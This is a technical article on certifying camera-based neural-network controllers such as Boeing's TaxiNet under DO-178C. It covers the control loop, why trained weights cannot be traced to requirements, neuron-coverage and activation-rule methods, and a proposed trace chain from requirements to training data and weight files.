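# Verifying learned perception controllers against written operating requirements

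## The control loop, the weights and the written requirement

A learned perception controller steers a machine using sensor data. It consists of a neural network and any control law that uses the network's output. Engineers have built such controllers to steer cars, guide aircraft along runways and find the runway during a landing, all from camera images. The network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by a training procedure. Aviation authorities approve safety-critical software on evidence that it meets its requirements, which are written statements of what a system must do and under which conditions. Verifying a learned perception controller means producing that kind of evidence even though no engineer chose the weights.

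Much of the research uses one example, TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on a runway's centreline using a camera. The system is small enough to write down in full.

### TaxiNet and its control loop

Boeing developed the neural network TaxiNet for a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. Cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline. Heading error is the angle between the direction the aircraft points and the direction of the runway. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. These studies run the system in X-Plane, a flight simulator that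 renders the camera images and records the aircraft's true position.

One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The camera takes an image of the runway ahead.
2. Software crops the image and shrinks it to the size that the network accepts.
3. The network computes an estimate of cross-track error and heading error.
4. The control law computes a steering angle from the two estimates.
5. The aircraft rolls forward at that steering angle, which changes its true position and heading.
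6. The camera takes the next image from the new position.

The last step closes the loop, because the controller's action changes what the sensor records next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write the camera as a function $o = h(s, \xi)$, where $o$ is the image, $s$ is the state of the vehicle (for TaxiNet, its offset and heading), and $\xi$ stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light, weather and which dash of the centreline is in view. Steps 3 to 5 are ordinary arithmetic once the image is available, but there is no formula for $h$.

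The motion and the control law fit on three lines. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give them for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport, with $p$ for cross-track position, $\theta$ for heading error and $\phi$ for the steering angle. With a subscript $k$ that counts time steps of length $\Delta t$, they are:

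$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \Delta t\; v \sin\theta_k$$

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{v\,\Delta t}{L}\tan\phi$$

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

The speed $v$ is 5 m/s, and $L$, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 m. The hats mark the network's estimates. The third line is a proportional control law, which steers back harder the further the aircraft is off the line or the more it points away from it. Its two constants make sense only with angles in degrees, since in radians an offset of 10 m would produce a steering angle of more than a full turn. Akinwande and colleagues add that the motion advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, while the steering angle changes once a second and stays fixed in between.

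Suppose the aircraft is 2 m off the centreline and parallel to it, and the network estimates both values correctly. The law gives $\phi = -1.48°$. After one second the aircraft has turned about 1.5° towards the line and moved about 6 cm closer. From the next image, the network estimates 1.94 m and −1.48°, and the law reduces the steering angle to about −0.78° because the heading term now partly cancels the offset term. This keeps the aircraft from swinging hard across the line.

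The perception error is the difference between the network's estimate of the state and the true state. The size of the error on a single image does not determine how far the vehicle will stray. If one image produces a 2 m error while an aircraft is on the centreline, the aircraft drifts roughly 20 cm to the side before correct estimates bring it back. If every image produces the same 2 m error, the aircraft settles 2 m from the centreline and stays there, while the network reports an offset of zero.

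### Several networks, and the end-to-end alternative

The name TaxiNet covers networks of very different sizes. The one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million tunable parameters, and takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. It is paired with a slightly more complex controller than the one above, a standard PID controller, which responds to the accumulated error and the error's rate of change as well as its current size.

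At the other end, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, designed a network small enough for proof tools. They crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the image to grey, divide it into 128 boxes and keep the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each box. Then they shift all values so that their mean is 0.5, which helps the network cope with changes in lighting. The runway markings still show in the resulting 8-by-16-pixel image. Katz and colleagues used this format for their proofs. A later version, in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), sorts the aircraft's position into one of five ranges and its heading into one of three, instead of outputting a distance and an angle.

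All of these keep a state estimate between the image and the steering command. An end-to-end network has no such estimate and maps pixels directly to a command. Julian and colleagues converted the first design into the second. The last layer of their network and their proportional control law are both linear, so they multiplied them together to get a single network that maps the small image straight to a rudder command. The merged network behaves as before, but it no longer outputs a distance or an angle that an engineer could compare with the aircraft's true position, which leaves only the command and the resulting motion to check. The control law can also be learned. In an emergency-braking benchmark for cars that Akinwande and colleagues use, one network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and a second network, trained by trial and error in simulation, converts distance and speed into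 a braking command 20 times a second.

### Weights and training

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not:

$$y = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The numbers $w_1$ to $w_n$ and the constant $b$ are the weights (engineers often call $b$ a bias and count it separately). The first layer takes pixel values as its inputs, and each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs. Julian and colleagues' small network has 32 such units in three layers, followed by a layer that outputs the two estimates. It has about 750 weights, calculated from the layer sizes they give.

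Training sets the weights from labelled examples, a procedure called supervised learning. Each example pairs an image with the correct answer, here the true cross-track error and heading error at the moment of the image. In a simulator such labels cost almost nothing, because the program can place the aircraft anywhere and record both the picture and the position. A loss function then measures how wrong the network is over all $N$ examples. A common choice for estimates of this kind is the mean squared error, where $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $x_i$ an image and $s_i$ its label:

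$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_w(x_i) - s_i \rVert^2$$

The training algorithm starts from random weights. It computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. Engineers choose the examples, the loss and the layout of the layers, and the algorithm finds the values of the weights.

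Developers usually divide their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) uses the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to choose settings such as the number of layers. A separate team keeps the test set from the developers so that they cannot get a good score by tuning to it.

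The networks considered here are frozen, meaning that their weights do not change after training, and the same image always gives the same output. Online learning keeps adjusting the weights during operation. Durand and colleagues exclude it because an aircraft would then be running a model that nobody had verified. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, exclude it because it adds complexity. The first version of ARP6983/ED-324, the planned industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, also covers only frozen models from supervised learning, according to The Air Current, an aviation news publication.

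### How certified software answers to requirements

The central document for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. The first edition of DO-178 dates from 1982, well before trained networks were considered for aircraft controls. DO-178C is not law, but the European regulator's guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), recognises it as one acceptable means of compliance. An applicant may propose another if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the regulator approves it.

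Work under DO-178C starts at the level of the aircraft. Safety engineers list the functions of each system and ask how bad the consequences would be if each one failed or misbehaved. The severity of the worst case sets the assurance level, which is how rigorously the component's developers must work. In Durand and colleagues' illustrative analysis of an automated landing, a wrong pitch angle counts as catastrophic, so the function falls under level A, with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per approach. Failing to detect the runway by camera counts as major, which means level C and one in ten thousand.

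The level decides which of the document's objectives apply. Dmitriev and colleagues tabulate them, and the part that concerns requirements and code comes down to this:

| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | High-level requirements needed | Low-level requirements and source code among the objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Yes | Yes |
| B | Hazardous | Yes | Yes |
| C | Major | Yes | Yes |
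| D | Minor | Yes | No |
| E | No safety effect | No | No |

Levels A, B and C differ in how many further objectives apply and in how often someone other than the developer must do the checking.

The requirements form a chain. System requirements define what the whole system must do, and engineers allocate some of them to software. High-level requirements then specify how the software behaves at its boundary with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write source code directly from them, as the certification specialist George Romanski explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Engineers then test the code against the requirements.

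For TaxiNet's handwritten steering law, for example, the system requirement might be that the aircraft stays near the centreline. A high-level requirement would be that, once a second, the steering function outputs an angle that reduces the reported offset and heading error. The low-level requirement would give the formula, with its constants 0.74 and 0.44, its units and the largest angle the nose wheel can take. The code is a few lines long, and a test can check that it returns −1.48° for an offset of 2 m and a heading error of zero.

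Developers record traces between these items, linking each requirement to the design, code and tests derived from it. Reviewers must be able to follow the links in both directions. They can start from a requirement to confirm that some code implements it and some test exercises it, or from a line of code to find the requirement that justifies it. For example, a reviewer who finds the constant 0.74 in the steering code can trace it to the formula in the low-level requirement, and from there to the reason the function exists. Code that can't be traced to a requirement may add behaviour that nobody asked for.

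### Verification, validation and the operational design domain

Verification checks whether a product meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements, taken together, describe the product's intended purpose. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They point out that software can satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function if those requirements do not properly refine the ones above them. They also found that DO-178C relies on a separate system-level safety process to get the system requirements right. A TaxiNet controller that holds the centreline to the centimetre will meet a centreline requirement even if it drives into a parked truck, and Asaadi and colleagues accordingly treat obstacle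 avoidance as a separate property.

A requirement must also state where it applies. The operational design domain is the declared set of conditions in which a system may be used, such as place, weather, light and speed. Durand and colleagues want the list to be exhaustive and to include how often each condition is expected to occur, since a failure probability depends on the frequency of the hard cases. Nobody has published a certified domain for TaxiNet, which remains a research system, but the conditions that Fremont and colleagues specified for their tests suggest what one might look like. They cover daylight from 6 am to 6 pm, six types of cloud, dry weather or rain, and starting points along 2,000 m of runway, up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30° off its direction. Katz and colleagues drew the images for their proof from 200 m of a single runway. A claim that holds in the smaller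 domain may well fail in the larger one, so a claim should include its domain.

### The requirement for TaxiNet

Boeing's main requirement for the system, as Fremont and colleagues report it, is that the aircraft shall always track the centreline to within 1.5 m. They translated it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. With an absolute value added so that it covers both sides of the line, it reads

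$$\Box\,(|\mathrm{CTE}| \le 1.5)$$

where CTE is cross-track error in metres and the box means "at every moment". The aircraft cannot meet this if it starts 8 m away, so for such runs they used a weaker form: within 10 seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline, and from then on it must stay there.

Other groups set different limits for the same task. Asaadi and colleagues use 2 m, based on their industrial partners' interviews with professional pilots. They class this limit as a matter of reliability, separate from the safety property that the aircraft does not veer off the side of the runway. Katz and colleagues prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and that the controller guides it towards the centre. In the recent formulation by Akinwande and colleagues, the runway's edges lie 10 m from the centreline. A result about the 10 m limit is therefore much weaker than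 Boeing's requirement, and the two are easy to confuse when both appear under the name TaxiNet.

In every version, the limit applies to the true cross-track error, which is the aircraft's actual sideways distance from its intended path. The network outputs an estimate of this error. That estimate, the image and the weights do not appear in the requirement.

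## Why trained weights cannot be traced to requirements one by one

Boeing's centreline requirement mentions neither the weights nor the steering constant 0.74. This omission alone does not prevent tracing, because developers can link handwritten code to the requirement through low-level requirements and traces. They cannot do the same for individual weights, partly because of the tasks people give neural networks and partly because of how the networks compute.

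### What engineers use a trace for

A trace can be as simple as a requirement number in a comment above a function. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such a comment does not formally justify the code. It is useful because of the work needed to write and check it. Checking the links in both directions exposes required functions that somebody forgot to implement and functions in the code that nobody asked for. Having to enter a requirement number beside every function also makes an engineer think about why the function is there.

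Suppose a reviewer tries to trace each requirement to particular weights in TaxiNet's weight file, and one requirement is that the network must cope with the shadow of the aircraft's nose on the runway. A network that fails on shadows has as many weights as one that copes with them, so the reviewer can't detect the failure by looking for missing weights. The reviewer can link the requirement only to the file as a whole.

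A reviewer who starts from the weights also cannot match each one to a requirement. If the network has learned to react to skid marks, which no requirement calls for, that behaviour is spread over weights that also serve the intended task, so the reviewer cannot question or delete it separately. Every weight has its value because the training algorithm reached it while reducing the loss. This is equally true in a bad network, so it does not show that a weight serves a requirement.

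### No low-level requirement to trace to

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that low-level requirements generally can't exist for tasks where a network is the right tool. If engineers could break such a task into subtasks precise enough to program, they could write the program themselves. They use a network because nobody has managed this well enough, so the obstacle lies more in the task than in the network. In computer vision, for example, networks that found better decompositions during training outperformed decades of hand-designed methods.

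In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues doubt that text or modelling techniques could describe every way a runway can look under all sensor, weather and light conditions. Developers of runway detectors instead use very large numbers of images and bet that these will complete the requirement.

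The argument applies to only part of the path from the camera to the steering command. In Julian and colleagues' small version of TaxiNet, an engineer could write a low-level requirement for each of the handwritten steps that prepare the image. Only the step that turns 128 brightness values into two estimates lacks such a requirement.

Some neural networks in aircraft implement functions that have a detailed specification, even though their individual weights have none. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a function that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. The older algorithm specifies the function because it already defines the right answer for each input. Camera-based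 perception has no earlier algorithm to copy.

Aravantinos and Diehl's paper has not passed peer review. The SAFECOMP conference on computer safety rejected it in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl included the reviews in an appendix. The reviewers mainly complained that the proposed replacements for traces were sketchy and narrow. None of them disputed the paper's claim that low-level requirements are missing.

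### What a single weight does

Even a perfect specification of the network's function would not give each weight a requirement of its own. A network with a single hidden unit is enough to see why. The unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the type described earlier that outputs zero for any negative sum. It multiplies the input $x$ by a weight $w$, and the output layer multiplies the result by a weight $v$:

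$$f(x) = v \max(0,\; w x)$$

The network $v\max(0, wx)$ outputs $6x$ for positive $x$ and zero for negative $x$ whether $(w, v)$ is $(2, 3)$ or $(6, 1)$. In general, multiplying $w$ by a positive number and dividing $v$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. If the unit also has an added constant, that must be multiplied as well. So a reviewer who asks why $w$ is 2 gets no answer, because it could just as well be 6 with $v$ changed to match.

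A weight's position in the file, like its value, has little meaning on its own. In a layer with ten hidden units, swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves every output the same, because the next layer adds up the same ten contributions in a different order. The ten units can be arranged in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders. Training starts from random values, so which unit ends up with which function depends partly on chance.

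Handwritten code also has some of this freedom. A programmer could write 0.74 as 2 × 0.37, and the steering law would still be traceable. Engineers could also remove the freedom from a network by convention, for example by scaling all units in the same way and sorting them. But changing a weight would still have no fixed effect on the output. If $w$ grows by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by $v\,x\,\delta$ while the unit is active and stays the same while it is inactive. The effect depends on the image and on the other weights, and in a deep network on very many of them. By contrast, raising the steering constant from 0.74 to 0.75 always adds 0.01° of steering for each metre of reported offset.

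A constant that can be traced to a requirement can lose that traceability when it is combined with trained weights. Julian and colleagues multiplied their steering law, whose numbers were traceable, into the last layer of their network, and the resulting weights could no longer be traced.

Aravantinos and Diehl also consider linking each weight to the training images that influenced it most. Training software could record such links automatically. They reject the idea as irrelevant in practice, because a reviewer who followed a link would not understand the weight or its connection to the images.

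### Coverage of code and of neurons

Engineers back up traces by measuring structural coverage. They run the tests derived from the requirements and record which parts of the code ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or superfluous code. DO-178C requires more thorough coverage at higher assurance levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also produce every outcome of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

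The program that evaluates a network consists of a few loops that multiply and add, and a single image runs through all of them. In a ReLU network, the main decision is the comparison with zero. All the units can share that line of code, so an image that leaves one unit positive and another at zero takes both branches. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore note that one test case can reach 100% coverage. Coverage would be the same for a well-trained network, a badly trained one and one with random weights.

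*DeepXplore* (2017), which introduced a testing tool of the same name, therefore counted neurons (another word for units) instead of lines of code. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test raises its output above a threshold $t$. For a test set $T$ and a network with neurons $N$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : f(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

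where $f(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, all 10,000 test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. That makes the measure look demanding. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%. Both results can be right, since coverage depends on the network and on $t$. But no requirement determines $t$, so an engineer has no principled way to tell a thorough test set from a lenient threshold.

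Later measures are finer. To measure $k$-multisection coverage, as *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines it, engineers record the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divide it into $k$ sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside that range. Other researchers adapted MC/DC. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a version that checks whether a sign change in one neuron can by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool that computes six such measures and applied it to several networks, including TaxiNet (*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, 2022).

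The case for using neuron coverage measures as evidence is weak. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* reports that faulty behaviour in corner cases still turned up after neuron coverage had reached 100%. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested robustness to small changes in the input, so its result doesn't rule out that coverage helps to find other kinds of defects. But nothing connects the measures to a requirement. High coverage on TaxiNet would mean that the test images drove the neurons through much of their usual range, but the images might not include a wet runway at dusk.

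### Does the missing trace matter?

In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Collins Aerospace engineer Cofer (2023) calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for machine learning because layers, neurons, weights and the individual lines of code that evaluate them do not represent design choices that trace back to specific requirements. On this view, a list of links from weights to requirements could fill a column in a compliance table without giving a reviewer any information. Cofer also rejects structural coverage because it is too easy to achieve and cannot detect unintended behaviour or missing requirements and data.

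Another response is to treat weights as configuration data instead of code. This is partly justified because training changes values in memory but not the program, a distinction that Aravantinos and Diehl also draw. Avionics developers also have long experience with databases and configuration files. They can give a weight file a version number, protect it against changes and check that the aircraft carries the approved copy. However, they cannot review it entry by entry. An inspector can compare a runway length in a navigation database with a survey of that runway, but has nothing to compare a weight of 2 with. Configuration management can therefore establish which weights are installed without showing whether they are any good.

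Vidot and colleagues regard the loss of traceability as a real gap because, without links in both directions, an applicant cannot show by tracing that the implementation is complete, and people can no longer follow how inputs lead to outputs. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) take a similar view in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*. They trained networks to spot other aircraft by camera at Xwing, a company that worked on aircraft automation, and they consider the parameters at least as important as the code that processes them. A process that traces only the code would therefore miss most of the function.

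These positions differ less than they seem to, since nobody in the debate claims that a single weight can be usefully linked to a requirement. Cofer drops the link but keeps one of its purposes. The central question of his talk is how to show that training introduced no unintended behaviour. For small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, but not for images, he expects formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense test data to answer it, even at level A. The traceability objective may therefore be irrelevant to weights, but someone still has to show that training introduced no unintended behaviour, and this is hardest for camera-based systems. One option, which Aravantinos and Diehl favour, is to trace the training data and the engineers' decisions instead. Another is to look for larger structures inside the network that do have a meaning.

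### Rules over internal activations

The value that a neuron outputs for a particular image is its activation. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that much of a network's logic lies in which neurons are on (positive) and which are off, and that patterns of this kind can serve as preconditions for a given output. Their group, based largely at NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, has since turned the method into a tool, which Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe. It works as follows:

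1. The tool runs the network on many images and records the activations in one inner layer.
2. It labels each image by whether some property holds, for instance that the network outputs the digit 5.
3. It fits a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions about single activations, that predicts the label.
4. It keeps the paths through the tree that end in a group of images with identical labels. The conditions along such a path form a rule.
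5. It tests the rule on other images or passes it to a solver, which tries to prove it.

A rule is a short list of inequalities. One rule in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) is that the image shows a 1 if the value of neuron 31 of a certain layer is at most 4.32 and that of neuron 45 is at most 1.94.

For a small digit classifier, Gopinath and colleagues proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The solver showed that the network outputs 5 throughout a region spanned by the training images that satisfy the rule. However, the rule concerns a layer of ten neurons that appears to be the network's last, with one neuron per digit. If so, the rule means little more than that the network outputs 5 when its score for 5 is high and the other scores are low. A rule for the digit 2, taken from an earlier layer of 32 neurons, was harder to prove. After 20 minutes the solver had ruled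 out six of the nine other digits and had run out of time on the rest. That rule also applied to only 18% of the test images it was meant to describe.

An experiment on a larger model gave worse results. Gopinath and colleagues tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image, on telling cars from trucks. They recorded 263,168 activations per image for 400 images that CLIP classified correctly and 97 that it got wrong, then extracted rules to separate the two groups. The rule for correct classifications made no mistakes on the images used to build it. The published percentages imply that on new images it held for 69 of 100 correct classifications and 34 of 49 wrong ones, about 69% of each group, so it could not tell them apart. With hundreds of thousands of activations and a few hundred images, a decision tree will almost certainly find some neurons that separate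 the groups by chance. Gopinath and colleagues still see potential in these rules.

### Feature-guided analysis of TaxiNet

Rules about the network's output are of limited use for tracing, because requirements are about the scene. The same group therefore replaced the output with features that a person can name, a method they call feature-guided analysis. Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the resulting rules can link a network to high-level requirements. They tried the method on TaxiNet. They worked with Boeing's experts to choose features such as the centreline, shadows, skid marks, position and heading, and labelled 450 runway images by hand. They used half of the images to build the rules and half to check them.

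Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) list the results next to their own in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*. Precision is the share of images satisfying a rule that show the feature. Recall is the share of images with the feature that satisfy the rule.

| Feature | Conditions in the rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centreline present | 4 | 93.0% | 100.0% |
| Centreline absent | 2 | 100.0% | 12.0% |
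| Shadow present | 3 | 100.0% | 69.2% |
| Aircraft left of the line | 3 | 100.0% | 75.2% |
| Aircraft right of the line | 3 | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| Aircraft on the line | 6 | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Heading away from the line | 3 | 62.2% | 90.6% |
| Heading towards the line | 7 | 73.9% | 16.5% |

Some of these rules are impressive for so few conditions. A heat map of the pixels behind the rule for "centreline present" also highlighted the centreline itself, which suggests that the neurons respond to the right thing. But the rule for an aircraft on the line, the state the requirement is about, was wrong more than six times out of seven. The network exists to estimate position, so its inner layers must carry that information, but evidently not in a form that a handful of thresholds on single neurons can capture. A failed rule therefore doesn't prove that the network lacks the feature. The rule for a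 missing centreline caught 12% of the cases, although an operator would most want to know about those.

The samples were small, and Formica and colleagues point out that a rule for runways without skid marks, which was wrong on every test image it applied to, was based on only five training images. They could not repeat the experiment because the TaxiNet data belong to Boeing and the original code is not public, so they reimplemented the method and applied it to handwritten digits and to microscope images of three types of lymphoma. Average precision on test images rose to 99.6% for the digits and 99.4% for the lymphoma images, with recall of 60% and 46%, respectively.

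These figures are less encouraging for TaxiNet than they look. The features were mostly classes that the networks had been trained to output, such as the digit 1, or groups of those classes, such as the digits with a straight stroke. It is not surprising that a network's last layers represent its output. The labels for the lymphoma image patches also came from a network, which had the same published design as the one under study. Neither dataset tests whether a network separately represents something it was not trained to output, such as a shadow.

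The rules also depend on the training run. When Formica and colleagues retrained the same network design on different portions of the data and extracted new rules, average recall ranged from 75% to 85% for digits and from 67% to 90% for lymphoma, while precision hardly changed. Anyone who retrains a network has to extract the rules again, because neuron 45 may have a different role after retraining.

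A deeper difficulty is that the link is made in reverse order. Programmers write code to meet an existing low-level requirement, but an activation rule is extracted from the finished network and describes what it learned. If TaxiNet had learned to follow skid marks, the method could produce an accurate rule for doing so, and the link would look sound even though nobody had asked for that behaviour.

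In practice the rules work better as a diagnostic aid. Gopinath's group used them to sort unlabelled images and found that TaxiNet was much less accurate on images with shadows or dark skid marks. This serves part of the purpose of tracing, but only for features that someone thought of beforehand. Rules can also describe failures directly. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports a rule that applied to 755 of 5,554 TaxiNet inputs, and the network's output was wrong on all 755. The rule was derived from the same inputs and doesn't explain the errors, but it could help flag doubtful images during operation.

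### Specifications in terms of concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, start from the other end and let people write the specification before anyone looks at the activations. Their language compares how strongly a network represents two named concepts. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, an engineer might require

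$$\mathrm{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

so that whenever the network outputs "truck", its internal representation of the image must be closer to wheels than to ears. A network that recognised trucks for the wrong reason could fail this even if all its answers were correct.

To give "wheels" a meaning inside the network, they use CLIP, which turns images and captions into vectors in the same space. They average CLIP's vectors for several captions that mention wheels and call the result $\bar{c}$. They also fit a matrix $M$ and a vector $d$ that convert the network's own internal vector for an image, $f_{\mathrm{enc}}(x)$, into an approximation of CLIP's vector for that image. The strength of the concept is then the cosine of the angle between the two:

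$$\mathrm{strength}(x) = \cos\big(M f_{\mathrm{enc}}(x) + d,\; \bar{c}\big)$$

This means engineers do not have to label images by hand for each concept. Checking also takes less computation, because the solver can work on the short internal vectors instead of CLIP's large image encoder.

The result depends on how accurate the conversion is. Mangal and colleagues define satisfaction relative to a particular map from concepts to numbers, so if the map is poor, a proof can be correct but concern the wrong quantity. They choose $M$ and $d$ to minimise the average squared error over a set of images, which does not limit the error for any single image. The meaning of "wheels" also depends on CLIP, whose own weights nobody can trace to a requirement.

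The method was demonstrated on a classifier with ten everyday categories. For a taxiing aircraft, it might support a specification such as "do not report a position unless the centreline is more strongly present than grass". The 1.5 m limit is harder to express because its specification language ranks concepts by strength and has no term for a distance in metres.

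## Tracing requirements to data, training records and the deployed file

Nobody can write a low-level requirement for the learned part of TaxiNet, but engineers do give the training software everything it needs to produce the weights. Aravantinos and Diehl base their substitute for traces on these inputs, which are the training dataset, the network's architecture and the "learning configuration" (the loss function, training settings, random seeds, and software and hardware versions). In their scheme, these three inputs replace the low-level requirements and the software design. The source code consists of the weight values and the handwritten program that evaluates the network.

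Evaluation on the validation and test sets also replaces tests against high-level requirements, although no one can expect a network to get every image right. Tests against low-level requirements are dropped because those requirements no longer exist.

With a breakdown of the operating domain at one end and the executable at the other, this gives a chain that a reviewer can follow link by link:

| Link | Record | Reviewer's check | Error it can reveal |
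|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement to domain breakdown | Conditions and ranges, with the requirement's number | Do the parts together cover the declared domain? | A forgotten condition, such as rain |
| Domain breakdown to labelled data | Source, label, processing steps and part of the domain for each image | Count the images in each part and measure some labels again | A condition without images, or wrong labels |
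| Requirement to architecture | Layers, input size, outputs and reasons for choosing them | Do the outputs fit the steering law? | A heading in radians where the law expects degrees |
| Requirement to training configuration | Loss function, settings, seeds and versions | Does the loss penalise the errors that matter? | A loss that ignores one of the two estimates |
| Data, architecture and configuration to weight file | Version numbers and a checksum of the file | Repeat the training and compare | Weights from an outdated dataset |
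| Weight file to executable | Conversion steps, tools and permitted differences | Run the same images through both | A conversion that changed the outputs |

The fourth link is easy to overlook. The mean squared error from the first section adds the squared offset error to the squared heading error. With labels in metres and degrees, a heading error of 10° contributes 100 to this sum. If somebody converts the heading labels to radians, the same error contributes only 0.03, so heading has almost no effect on training. A reviewer can find this mistake in the configuration but not in the weights.

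Car makers have a similar sequence in USCAR's *DL-SPICE*, a guideline for deep-learning components in vehicles. It starts with component requirements, moves to dataset and model development, and ends with generating and verifying the target code.

### The domain coverage model

A reviewer learns very little from tracing images directly to a requirement. If a car must recognise obstacles in towns, every picture in the dataset will show a town, so all of them trace to the same sentence and none has a justification of its own. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore insert a domain coverage model, which divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image traces to a part, and each part traces to the requirement. Writing down the parts can also expose an unclear requirement, such as one that leaves open whether a motorway inside the city limits counts as urban. One of the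 paper's reviewers thought the model looked much like an operational design domain, and for a camera network it is more or less an operational design domain divided into bins.

The trace table below is an example for TaxiNet, using the requirement that the aircraft stays within 1.5 m of the centreline in daylight, in dry weather or rain. The bins and image counts are made up.

| Bin | Light | Weather | Runway marking | Training images | Test images |
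|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | High sun | Dry | Clear | 4,200 | 840 |
| T2 | High sun | Dry | Worn | 1,100 | 220 |
| T3 | High sun | Rain | Clear | 1,500 | 300 |
| T4 | High sun | Rain | Worn | 400 | 80 |
| T5 | Low sun | Dry | Clear | 2,000 | 400 |
| T6 | Low sun | Dry | Worn | 500 | 100 |
| T7 | Low sun | Rain | Clear | 300 | 60 |
| T8 | Low sun | Rain | Worn | 0 | 0 |

T8 is empty. The network has seen worn markings, rain and low sun separately, so it may still handle all three together, or it may follow the glare on the wet surface instead of the faded paint. The average error on the 2,000 test images would be the same either way.

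The developers can fill the bin with new photographs or simulated images. They could also try to show that the combination never occurs, which seems hopeless here. Or they can exclude it from the operational design domain, but then they have to write the exclusion into the requirement, and somebody has to keep the aircraft from taxiing in those conditions. A crew can see rain and a low sun, but it would also need to know the state of the paint on every runway. If the developers add images instead, the new dataset leads to new weights, and they must then renew every later record in the chain.

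Even a bin with many images may lack variety. The 4,200 images in T1 might all come from one afternoon, or from an aircraft that never left the centreline. Aravantinos and Diehl also want the data to cover the range of labels, which for TaxiNet are offset and heading. Dividing offset into four ranges and heading into three would split the eight bins into 96, with an average of about 104 training images each, but the parts of T7 would average only 25. Ten conditions with five ranges each would give almost ten million bins, nearly all of them empty.

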